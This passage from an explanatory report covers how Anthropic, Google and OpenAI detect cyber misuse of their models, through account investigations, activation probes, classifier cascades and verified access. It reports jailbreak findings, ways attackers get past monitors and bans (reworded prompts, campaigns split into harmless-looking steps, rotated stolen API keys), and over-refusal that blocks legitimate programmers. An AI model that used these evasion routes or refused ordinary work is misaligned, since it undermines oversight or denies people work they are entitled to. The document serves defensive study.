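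These results are good, but they measure the quality of the summaries, not how many abusive accounts the system finds. Sumers and colleagues also measured precision and recall for the harm tiers, using reviewers' decisions as the standard, but did not publish the figures. The review process is better at catching false alarms than missed cases, because a reviewer who sees a harmless-looking report has little reason to open the conversations behind it.

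The summarizer can flag harms that nobody specified, unlike a classifier trained for a fixed list. It flagged attempts to buy components and precursors for explosives, which its instructions did not explicitly cover. But apart from the activity of known testers, the most harmful behaviour the team found at that stage was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

Anthropic also monitors cyber misuse in this way, but it has not said that the method found either the extortionist or GTG-1002. A single pass over hundreds of summaries would also have covered only part of GTG-1002's activity, because the group sent thousands of requests at its peak. Its use of several accounts would have split the evidence further.

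### From accounts to sequences

An account summary can still mislead if the monitor gives too much weight to the number of hacking techniques listed. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100.

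The score adds three components: the threat posed by the user, Claude's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. With addition, someone who builds working malware still receives a substantial score before there is a known victim. The drawback is that the score measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

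The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27), explaining about 7% of the variation. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. GTG-1002 used it for 30, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts did, but received the maximum score of 100. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software that let Claude carry out one stage after another and choose what to do next.

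The stage of the attack was more informative. Only 54 accounts used Claude to spread from one machine to others inside a network, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The comparison is partly circular, because the score includes Anthropic's judgement of how much Claude contributed to the harm. The study also covers only banned accounts, so it can't show how often legitimate testers produce the same sequence, which Anthropic would need to know to estimate false positives.

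After the study, Anthropic began developing signals for sequences of actions, such as a multi-step attack carried out without human direction, or one in which Claude decides where to go next. It also updated its text classifiers and expanded its use of probes, which read the model's internal activity. By June 2026, safeguards on its most capable models immediately blocked some requests, including those to develop ransomware or steal data in bulk.

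### What came from fraud and spam investigation

Fraud and spam teams have long used one fraudulent account to find others with the same payment card, device, internet address or pattern of activity, and then closed them together. Anthropic's reports on other cases show that its investigators work in much the same way, though it has not explained which links between accounts it used in the extortion and GTG-1002 cases.

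In October 2024, a North Korean group created four accounts from internet addresses and domains that security companies had already reported. Automated checks banned two of them before anyone entered a prompt, and the group abandoned the other two. These checks don't depend on the subject of a conversation, so Anthropic can use them equally well against spammers and spies.

Anthropic also learned from public reports that North Koreans were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs under false identities, and it found more accounts with information from private partners. After banning the accounts, it improved its system for storing known indicators and matching them to activity on its platform. The August 2025 report on the extortionist also covers this scheme, a romance scam service and a shop for stolen credit cards, so the same team was investigating fraud and hacking.

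Anthropic says its team also compares unusual bursts of activity with an account's typical use, checks its own records against outside threat data and follows hacker forums. The team exchanges leads with competitors as well. A tip from OpenAI about a returning offender helped it find a network of fake political posts in Kenya.

Linking accounts can lead to bans that an account's conversations would not justify on their own. In 2026 Anthropic linked nine accounts to a team in Russia that was building software for armed drones. Eight contained only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic's practice in such cases was to ban every account it could connect to the people involved, which makes sense if they would otherwise switch to another account. But if a link is mistaken, a person could lose an account for sharing an internet address with an attacker.

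Methods for investigating spam carried over to hacking fairly easily, but hackers need to be caught sooner. A spam team can usually accept finding an operation only after it has started, because each message does little damage, whereas hackers can do lasting harm before the first ban. In its August 2025 report, Anthropic described a Chinese group that had used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam and seemed to have breached major telecommunications companies. In another case, malware appeared on VirusTotal, a site where people submit suspicious files, within two hours of Claude writing the code.

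The North Korean accounts are the exception. Anthropic could act early against them because other companies had already identified the group's infrastructure. When no one has identified an attacker before, an investigation mostly limits the damage and prepares Anthropic for the next case.

### How much outsiders can verify

Outsiders can check little of the November report on GTG-1002. Anthropic named no victims and published no internet addresses, malicious files or other traces that security teams could search for in their own records. It said it was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored the group but did not give its evidence. Three months earlier, it had been more specific about a lesser criminal, publishing the web address and contact details of a ransomware seller.

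The central claim, that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, rests on Anthropic's own analysis of request volumes, timing and patterns of activity. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected its shorter public summary from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. That rate is still too fast for a person, but any automated script can match it, so speed alone doesn't show whether Claude or the attackers' software was making the decisions. In the full report, Anthropic also cites evidence that Claude took in far more data than it wrote out, which fits a model that was analysing stolen material.

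Anthropic had some reasons to withhold details. Victims may not want publicity, and describing the detection methods in detail would help future attackers, which is why Sumers and colleagues withheld the exact instructions for their summarizer. Anthropic also included facts that made the attack look less impressive: Claude sometimes invented credentials or presented public information as a secret discovery, and most of the targets apparently escaped. These admissions make the report somewhat more credible, but they don't replace evidence that others can test.

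The September 2026 report partly answers the criticism by including internet addresses, domains and other indicators for several cases. It also links one espionage case to an attack method based on hotel networks that Microsoft had described in July. But The National (2026) quoted an X user who complained that Anthropic was again publishing claims "that cannot be verified".

### Faster attacks and stolen accounts in 2026

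The 2026 report covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop led its coverage with the claim that AI had removed the skill advantage of state hackers over lone criminals. Guru and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.28 between technical skill and the rest of the risk score, which fits that claim, though their figures also come from Anthropic.

Several of the attacks were over within hours. At one software company, the intruders went from first access to bulk theft in hours. At another organisation, they used a single stolen credential to take full control of its cloud systems in about three hours. Another criminal attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. The investigation into GTG-1002 took more than twice as long as the longest of these attacks.

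Hackers also broke in quickly before AI, so these times don't measure Claude's contribution. The number of victims one person could handle is better evidence. One French-speaking activist pursued 42 targets, mostly connected to European politics, and broke into at least 14. Anthropic stresses that it chose cases that were notable rather than typical.

Guru and colleagues found that the share of banned accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33.5% in the first half of their study to 56.1% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

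Some attackers have also made account bans less useful. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes with which software connects to a customer's Claude account, and switched between them so that the requests blended in with those of the keys' owners. Closing such an account cuts off a victim, while cancelling only the key lets the attacker move to another. Investigators therefore have to recognise one attacker's behaviour across many customers' accounts.

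Banned users also return. In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study changes that could make a virus more dangerous. The resulting investigation uncovered a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries hidden access to Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks and alerted governments and other labs. The operator returned within days, and within weeks was using new subscriptions under new identities. The platform's customers continued to reach Claude through services that do not retain conversations, so Anthropic would have had little material to summarize.

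## Anthropic's and Google's classifiers that read a model's internal activity

Anthropic's investigations of hackers mostly limited damage that had already begun. To stop an attack sooner, a lab has to check exchanges while they are happening, and it has to check nearly all of them, because requests for help with hacking look much like ordinary programming. A second language model can read the traffic, but running it takes a lot of computing power. In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published separate papers on a tool that needs less computing power, called a probe. It is a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the model already answering the user.

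### The cost of reading everything twice

The cost of running a language model grows with the size of the model and the amount of text it handles. A classifier that is itself a language model has to read the same text as the model it guards, so an equally capable one could double the cost, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were smaller and added about 24% to the cost, mostly by reading long prompts a second time. Programmers' prompts are often long because they may include whole collections of code.

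A smaller classifier costs less but makes more mistakes. The alternative is a cascade, in which a cheap check sees all the traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a better, more expensive one. If the cheap check costs *p*, the full classifier costs *c* (both as shares of the main model's compute) and the cheap check passes on a share *e* of the traffic, then

added cost = *p* + *e* × *c*.

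If running a full classifier on all traffic adds 25% to compute, running it only on the 2% that a lighter first check forwards adds 0.02 × 25% = 0.5%. The total overhead is that 0.5% plus the compute for the first check.

The first check can also have more false positives than a classifier that blocks replies, because a flagged exchange only gets a closer look. But it has to use very little compute. Anthropic first tried a small language model that used a third as much compute as the full classifier and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. If running the full classifier on all traffic would have taken 100 units of compute, the small model took about 33 and the full classifier took 10. The small model therefore accounted for 77% of the remaining compute, so replacing it was the obvious next step.

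### From activations to a score

As a language model processes each token, every one of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The model uses them to work out what comes next and then discards them. If *h* is the list for one token, a linear probe computes

*s* = *w*·*h* + *b*.

Here *w* contains one weight for each number in *h*. The probe multiplies each number by its weight, then adds up the results and a constant *b* to get the score *s*. A standard function turns *s* into a probability between 0 and 1. Developers choose *w* and *b* by training on exchanges labelled harmful or harmless, without changing the main model.

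A probe needs little extra computation because the main model has already done nearly all of it. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic estimate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, a model that Google lets people download, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations to read the same token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

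Developers also have to decide which layers to read. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026), a paper on using a model's internal states for moderation, argues that different layers encode different kinds of information, so it is better to search for the useful layers than to choose one in advance. Anthropic's probe reads all the layers and did worse in tests when it read fewer. Google's probe reads one layer near the middle.

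A probe gives a score for every token, and a single stray high score should not stop a reply. During training, Anthropic averages the scores over 16 tokens. In use it keeps a running average,

*A*ₜ = *αs*ₜ + (1 − *α*)*A*ₜ₋₁,

where *α*, a number between 0 and 1, determines how quickly older tokens lose their influence. The system has to remember only one number from one token to the next.

Anthropic also changed how training penalises mistakes. A label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange often begins harmlessly. Its first output classifier was penalised at every token of a harmful reply that it had not yet recognised as harmful. The probe's training instead gives each position *t* the weight

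exp(*z*ₜ/*τ*) / Σ exp(*z*ₖ/*τ*), summed over all positions *k*,

where *z* is the averaged score and *τ* controls how strongly the weight favours high scores. Positions that the probe considers harmless count for almost nothing, so it can give a low score to a harmless opening and still raise the alarm later. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a heavy weight, which is appropriate because one alarm can end the reply.

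### Anthropic's second-generation classifiers

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes before they added probes. They replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the prompt, because testing had exposed weaknesses in judging the two apart. This was more robust but cost 50% more. They then built the cascade with the small language model. In the final system, a probe checks every exchange in place of that model. When its score passes a threshold, a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reads the exchange too. The final score is

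0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The table compares the four systems. A jailbreak is high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Compute (first row = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
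| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two language models | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The clearest result is that the final system needs about a fortieth of the compute of the exchange classifier. Probes account for a factor of eight, and the earlier cascade and newer, more efficient classifiers account for the rest. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system for a month on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a shadow deployment, which means it scored real traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of the traffic on to the second check. If a full classifier adds 25% to compute, the formula above gives an overall increase of about 1.4%. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an increase of about 1% for traffic to Claude Opus 4, which is plausible because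 the company had also reduced the compute needed for the second check.

The final system refused 0.05% of real traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by the new paper's rebuilt version of the original design. Anthropic's larger figure, an 87% drop, compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% it measured for the original system in early 2025. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one, which suggests that the probe saved a great deal of compute but caused a few more refusals.

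If ten in a million exchanges were truly about weapons and the system caught them all, 2% of its refusals would be correct, compared with less than 0.3% for the first generation.

The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. People spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. Nobody found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Cunningham and colleagues call this the strongest result of the four, but the counts are small. At the rate observed for the oldest design, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, but would produce one or none by chance about 12% of the time. At the earlier cascade's rate, they would produce one or none nearly half the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the questions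 and rewards during the programme.

Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, using automated tools and considerable effort. The final system has the same two-step structure, so its clean record against bounty hunters might not hold against such experts.

The probe also makes somewhat different mistakes from the classifier behind it, so the two protect better together. On a set of about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the classifier's also let fewer attacks through than averaging the two classifiers' scores. By itself, the probe nearly matched the Haiku-based classifier on these attacks, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions, which is a good reason not to let it refuse requests alone.

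### Google's trouble with long prompts

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's faster models. They chose cyberattacks partly because harmful requests are hard to distinguish from defensive work. They therefore included harmless questions in the test data that resembled harmful ones, such as how hackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017. The probes read only the user's side of the exchange, not Gemini's reply.

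Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Training a probe on such prompts cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones, because the activations no longer fit in the memory of Google's chips. The team therefore wanted a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones. The usual designs failed badly at this; a linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts.

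The probe fails because it averages scores across all tokens. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores +5 and every other token scores −1. If a prompt has 100 tokens of each kind, the average is +2 and the probe flags it. If the same 100 harmful tokens appear in a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without them. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight than others, still missed 88%.

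Taking the highest score instead of the average solves this problem but causes false alarms, since a few tokens in a million harmless ones will probably look suspicious. One probe using MultiMax, the team's version of this approach, missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts, and another flagged 82% of them. The team selected a design that averages the scores within each stretch of ten tokens, giving more weight to the relevant ones, and then takes the highest average. A short run of suspicious tokens can trigger it, but a single odd token is less likely to. Anthropic smooths its scores over neighbouring tokens for the same reason.

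| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short harmless security questions flagged | Reworded attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 11.4% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.1% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 7.0% | 35.5% |
| Selected probe, highest ten-token average | 3.0% | 1.2% | 6.7% | 42.5% |
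| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted as a classifier | 6.1% | 0.7% | 14.1% | 20.7% |

The selected probe performs almost as well on long prompts as the one that takes more resources to train. Google also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. After about 2,500 attempts, AlphaEvolve produced a probe of similar quality. It also independently produced two designs similar to MultiMax.

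To choose the thresholds, Kramár and colleagues combined the errors into one weighted figure. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a harmless security question. They explain the weights by saying that real attacks are rare. The weights also favor ordinary programmers over security professionals, who would see many more false alarms.

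The last column of the table shows results for attacks that a language model had reworded to make them harder to recognise. The selected probe missed more than two fifths of these, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash did. Kramár and colleagues conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Anthropic is more optimistic and says that manipulating a model's internal representations is much harder than tricking its final output.

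The two sets of results don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic's probe covers weapons questions and reads every layer, over both the prompt and the reply. The reply may reveal what a disguised question was about. Google's selected probe also beat Flash on a fixed set of known jailbreaks, missing 2.4% of them while Flash missed 8.7%. But the results on reworded attacks show that reading activations doesn't by itself make a classifier hard to fool.

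### Pairing the probe with Gemini

Google's probe can flag a prompt on its own, whereas a high probe score in Anthropic's final system always triggers the second classifier. Google's cascade treats a prompt as harmless if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and flags it if the score is above an upper one. A prompted Gemini model decides the cases in between.

Pairing the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower combined error than using Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The saving is similar to that in the worked example, where the probe forwards 2% of traffic. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash gave the best balance, and sending more made the results worse. The margins of error are wide and overlap for most settings, so the cost saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

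Google has since added probes for detecting cyber misuse to public versions of Gemini. Kramár and colleagues say only that, after a high score, the system can run a "misuse mitigation" instead of continuing the answer. Their test results therefore don't show how often Gemini blocks a request or what happens to the user's account.

### The six cyber probes for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the model had found more than 500 previously unknown vulnerabilities in open-source software during testing. This skill is useful to both defenders and attackers. Anthropic announced that it had developed six new cybersecurity probes to help "track different forms of potential misuse". According to SC Media, the probes monitor the model's activations while it generates a response.

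At launch, the stated purpose of the probes was detection. A flag could presumably lead to actions that Anthropic already took against accounts, such as warnings, restrictions and bans. Anthropic said only that it might introduce real-time intervention to block abuse "in the near future". SC Media quotes the company's warning that blocking would create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work.

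Google's figures help explain the caution, although they come from different models and probes. Even Gemini 2.5 Flash, a full language model, wrongly flagged one in seven short harmless security questions and one in five longer harmless conversations about security. Blocking at those rates would obstruct the people who find and fix vulnerabilities. Recording a flag and waiting for a pattern disrupts their work much less, but it gives an attacker more time.

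Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model notes that the Responsible Scaling Policy set no capability threshold for cyber risks at any level, so no formal threshold required the probes. Anthropic's cyber tests could also no longer measure further progress, as the model solved nearly every task in one of them when allowed 30 attempts. Anthropic still gave priority to better monitoring, and the card cites the extortion campaign and GTG-1002 as signs that the threat was changing. The cyber probes therefore followed abuse that Anthropic had already found, as did its later classifiers for conventional weapons.

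Anthropic went on to introduce blocking on its most capable models by June 2026. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 5.5 later became the first Opus model to launch with cyber and biology safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, a more tightly guarded model.

### An old sequence with a new detector

The cascade in these systems is familiar from content moderation, where software has long screened everything and sent doubtful cases to slower reviewers. Kramár and colleagues trace the technique in machine learning to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, which quickly rejected most of an image and examined the rest more closely. OpenAI's biology monitor also has two tiers, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that its first tier screens for a subject, while theirs screens for attempts to get harmful help.

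Like the classifiers of May 2025, Anthropic's probe is trained on synthetic exchanges based on written rules, and the second check still reads text. For the version they tested in most detail, Cunningham and colleagues had a larger Constitutional Classifier estimate the probability that each exchange was harmful, then trained the probe to reproduce those estimates.

Researchers introduced linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, in 2016 to study what information a model's layers contain, and only later used them to monitor misuse. Unlike ordinary moderation tools, probes require access to the model while it runs. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, for example, can score text from any source, so a developer can use it with another company's model. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, so a lab that releases a new model will generally have to train a new probe.

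A separate moderation service therefore can't run a probe on Claude or Gemini, because it receives only the words, not the activations. It could feed the words into its own model and probe that, but this would require the second reading that probes are meant to avoid. Businesses that build on Claude don't receive the activations either, so they depend on Anthropic to run the check. People who download an open model can probe it on their own machines, but the lab that published it can't make them do so.

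The mechanism is not specific to weapons. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* presents reusing a model's internal states as a way to reduce the computing needed for moderation in general, and Kramár and colleagues expect many of their findings to apply to other kinds of misuse. A lab that already runs a cyber probe could add one for fraud or spam with almost no extra computing, though it would still need good training examples and someone to act on the flags.

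## OpenAI's verified access for cybersecurity work

A better detector still flags many people who do legitimate security work. OpenAI lets these people prove who they are, then loosens the restrictions on their accounts. It launched this programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its programming tool Codex. OpenAI had started a smaller, invite-only trial in December 2025.

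GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale hacking, for example by attacking reasonably well-protected systems from start to finish on its own. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do this, but applied the High safeguards as a precaution, as it had for biology with ChatGPT agent. The model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's cyber tests. In one of them, it completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with eight for GPT-5.2-Codex, though the simulated networks had no defenders. It solved none of the more realistic multi-stage scenarios set by the security firm Irregular.

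### From a flagged request to a restricted account

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. A monitor also checks prompts, replies and the model's use of tools. Like the monitor for biology, it uses a topic classifier followed by a reasoning model.

When the monitor detects suspicious activity, OpenAI can send the request to GPT-5.2, an older model that is less capable at hacking. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a help page for Codex users, says users can see which model answered from a notice in the product and from the request logs. This fallback disrupts a wrongly flagged user's work less than a refusal would, but it leaves an attacker with a fairly capable model. Of the 11 simulated attacks that OpenAI gave to both models, a reasoning version of GPT-5.2 completed seven and GPT-5.3-Codex completed ten.

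OpenAI may reroute all of a user's requests after repeated flags, not only the suspicious ones, according to *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a post on a developer's blog about Codex. OpenAI also records strikes against each account and refers some high-risk cases to human experts. It can warn the user, restrict access to the model's advanced cyber abilities, or suspend or ban the account.

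A user whose account OpenAI has rerouted can regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining Trusted Access. To join, users must show that they are suitable people to do cybersecurity work, but they don't have to show that a flag was wrong, as they would in an ordinary appeal.

### What the monitor looks for

OpenAI focused its threat model on sustained campaigns, such as espionage or large-scale disruption. It treated phishing, basic malware and opportunistic ransomware as conventional abuse. Its taxonomy has three main classes.

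| Class | What it covers | Treatment at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk dual use | Legitimate or educational security work that could also support an attack | The model helps |
| High-risk dual use | Complex exploitation, automated searches for vulnerabilities, large-scale scanning and similar work, without theft or damage | Logged-in users have access under monitoring, but frequent users must verify their identity |
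| Harmful actions | Malware, theft of credentials or data, and destructive or unauthorised acts on other people's systems | The model refuses |

The system card is inconsistent about the middle class of abilities. It says logged-in users have access to them by default, but it also describes a model that withholds high-risk information and otherwise answers as helpfully as it can.

OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on hard cases labelled by cybersecurity experts. The table also includes the biology monitor from ChatGPT agent. OpenAI tested that monitor on hard cases too, but the two sets are not directly comparable.

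| Reasoning monitor | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Cybersecurity, model's replies | 88.8% | 24.1% |
| Biology, ChatGPT agent | 83.8% | 64.7% |

About three in four of the replies that the cyber monitor flagged were false positives. OpenAI accepted low precision in exchange for high recall, but acknowledges that false positives add to the review workload and can delay the discovery of real attackers.

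A correct flag doesn't prove that the user is an attacker. The monitor is designed to flag high-risk dual-use work as well as harmful actions, so a flag on a professional whose client has paid for a simulated attack counts as correct. The share of flags on malicious users is therefore probably lower than the measured precision.

Attackers can also get past the monitor. OpenAI's testers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks and found six that worked on all six test prompts. Another 14 worked on at least four of the prompts. In a separate 2,151-hour exercise, testers looked for content that the monitor had wrongly allowed, and experts confirmed 132 cases. OpenAI said it would fix the jailbreaks but didn't consider them a reason to delay the launch. The testers had used earlier models, and OpenAI updated the monitor several times during the testing.

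UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak in about ten hours. It fit in a single message, but attackers would need to retry it. It succeeded on 77.8% of OpenAI's test set with up to 200 attempts per request. If every request were equally difficult, each attempt would have about a 0.75% chance of success. As in biology, a real attacker would presumably be flagged many times before succeeding. But some requests may be much easier than others, and those could succeed before the account attracts attention.

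### Why the request is not enough

As in Anthropic's hacking cases, attackers and genuine testers can send the same requests, so neither a topic filter nor a more precise one can reliably separate them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in their code, and who may want to repair the code or break into a system that runs it.

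Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows why the wording of such a request is of little use. Take the odds to be the number of attackers for each defender among people doing security work. After a request arrives,

new odds = old odds × (rate at which attackers send it / rate at which defenders send it).

If both groups send the request equally often, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. With one attacker for every 999 defenders, blocking the request would obstruct 999 defenders to stop one attacker. If an identity check admitted 95% of the defenders and 5% of the attackers, verified users would include about 19,000 defenders for every attacker, without OpenAI having to judge any requests.

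These figures are invented, and the benefit depends on how many attackers the check keeps out. OpenAI doesn't expect its vetting to stop all of them. Its list of remaining risks includes failures by its identity-verification supplier and banned users who return under new names. An attacker who passes the check faces weaker safeguards than an unverified one.

Verifying a user's identity also doesn't show whether the system's owner has agreed to the test. OpenAI's biology policy applies regardless of who is asking, but its cyber policy depends partly on the owner's consent, which the company usually can't see. Its rules therefore limit approved users to systems that they own or have explicit permission to test. At first, the company relied mainly on users to follow this rule and on monitoring to catch those who didn't.

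### Checks on people and their accounts

OpenAI offered three routes to access at launch. Individuals could verify their identity through ChatGPT, and businesses could ask their OpenAI representative to give a whole team access. Researchers who needed more permissive models could apply to an invite-only programme. OpenAI's programme was much more open than Anthropic's exemptions from its biological classifiers, because it admitted individuals, while Anthropic had exempted only organisations it already knew.

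By May 2026, verified individuals and businesses used the general model GPT-5.5 with more precise safeguards, according to *GPT-5.5-Cyber and Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026). Approved researchers could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model. OpenAI required stronger verification for this model and intended it for specialist work such as authorised attacks on clients' systems.

From 1 June, OpenAI also required individuals with access to its most capable cyber models to switch on Advanced Account Security, a stricter way of signing in that disables passwords, codes sent by email or text message, and ordinary email recovery. The company later made physical security keys compulsory. These are small devices that a user must have in hand to sign in. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to comply and does not accept a passkey stored in software as a substitute. Because ordinary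 email recovery is disabled, someone who loses all their keys may lose the account permanently. Members must also be at least 18 and have an eligible paid plan.

These rules protect OpenAI as well as the user. A verified account is more useful to a thief than an ordinary one, because whoever controls it gets its permissions. But physical keys protect only the sign-in, so they would not have stopped the activist who used Claude for a month through stolen API keys, which let software connect without anyone signing in.

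### False positives and the promised change

Users complained that the safeguards flagged ordinary programming. Vaughan counted dozens of reported false positives by April 2026. In August, *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model* (Vaughan, 2026) cited at least six discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub that described the same pattern. Common programming words such as "token", "secrets", "sync" and "scan" seemed to trigger the classifier. A flag could carry over into unrelated sessions, and signing out did not clear it. Some affected users could not complete the identity check meant to restore their access.

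Complaints do not show how common the problem is, since users whose requests go through normally have nothing to report. OpenAI says it expects the problem to affect only a very small portion of traffic, but gives no figure. Other evidence suggests that security professionals were affected. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates from several labs' models, and OpenAI acknowledged the same month that its safeguards could block legitimate defensive work.

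A low rate of false flags does much more harm when a flag lasts beyond the request that triggered it. Suppose a programmer sends 1,000 harmless requests, and each has a 0.1% chance of triggering a flag. The chance of at least one flag is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If OpenAI reroutes only the flagged request, the programmer loses about one good answer in 1,000. If the flag also affects later work, the programmer can lose many times more.

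OpenAI said it planned to move from account-level to request-level checks "in most cases", and its Codex help page still described this as a plan in June 2026. But that month OpenAI also announced that the preview of GPT-5.6 combined real-time checks during generation with account-level signals and enforcement. The GitHub complaints suggest that some flags still carried over between users' sessions in August.

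The clearest evidence of OpenAI's practice in late 2026 is its rules for the API, which lets other software use its models. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can still temporarily suspend a user's or an organisation's access to a model if suspicious activity exceeds a set threshold. Customers whose data OpenAI does not retain face additional blocks on individual requests. OpenAI notes that Codex has different safeguards, so these rules do not establish what happens there. OpenAI seems to have added request-level checks and kept account-level ones.

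There is a good reason to keep both kinds of check. OpenAI says in its threat model that serious cyber risk is easier to assess across a whole operation than in single actions, and it warns in the card that an attacker could divide a campaign into steps that each look low-risk, much as GTG-1002 did with Claude. Request-level checks can miss such an attacker, though they are fairer to a programmer who has triggered one false alarm.

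### When the lab sees only a developer

Account enforcement is harder when OpenAI's customer is a business that builds its own product on the API. OpenAI sees the business's account, but the request may have come from any one of thousands of users. *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* (Goldman, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex without full API access, which would have let customers automate the model at scale.

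Safety identifiers, the per-user codes that OpenAI also uses in its biology enforcement, reduce this problem. If one user's activity exceeds the threshold, OpenAI can suspend that user's access after warnings and human review. Without identifiers, it may suspend the whole organisation. A customer can ask OpenAI to restore access before the seven-day restriction ends.

Identifiers let OpenAI enforce its rules more precisely without revealing who users are. Businesses have a strong reason to supply them, since they could otherwise lose access for everyone. But OpenAI depends on businesses to assign the identifiers properly. If a business lets people create new accounts freely, a suspended user may return with a new identifier. The same person would also probably have a different identifier in another company's product.

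Some business customers also have zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not keep their prompts or the model's replies after processing them. Automated checks can still flag requests, but OpenAI's staff can't read them later to see whether a pattern is malicious, as with the Azure customers whom Microsoft exempted from human review. This makes account enforcement harder and is probably why OpenAI adds request-level blocks for customers with zero data retention.

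OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that checking interactions one at a time can miss attackers who probe the safeguards repeatedly or work across several accounts. The company's proposed solution, called Private Safety Processing, works as follows:

1. The customer's content stays on infrastructure that the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers under encryption keys that only the customer holds.
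2. Automated systems look for signs of misuse across related interactions.
3. OpenAI receives a limited signal, such as the category and severity of the risk, and decides whether to act.
4. The customer can inspect the full alert and may share the content to support an appeal.

This restores some of the history needed for account enforcement, but OpenAI would still have to act on an automated judgement that its staff can't check against the conversation. A mistaken flag might stand unless the customer reveals confidential material. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August 2026 and planned to begin a wider release in September.

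OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, even for customers with zero data retention, because US law requires it to report apparent cases. It announced no similar exception for conversations about hacking.

Approval for Trusted Access does not include zero data retention, and customers may not pass their approval on to their own users. A security company can't, for instance, use its approval to put the less restricted model into a public product. OpenAI runs a separate programme for approved partners that want to build its cyber models into products and services for customers.

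### Models trained to refuse less

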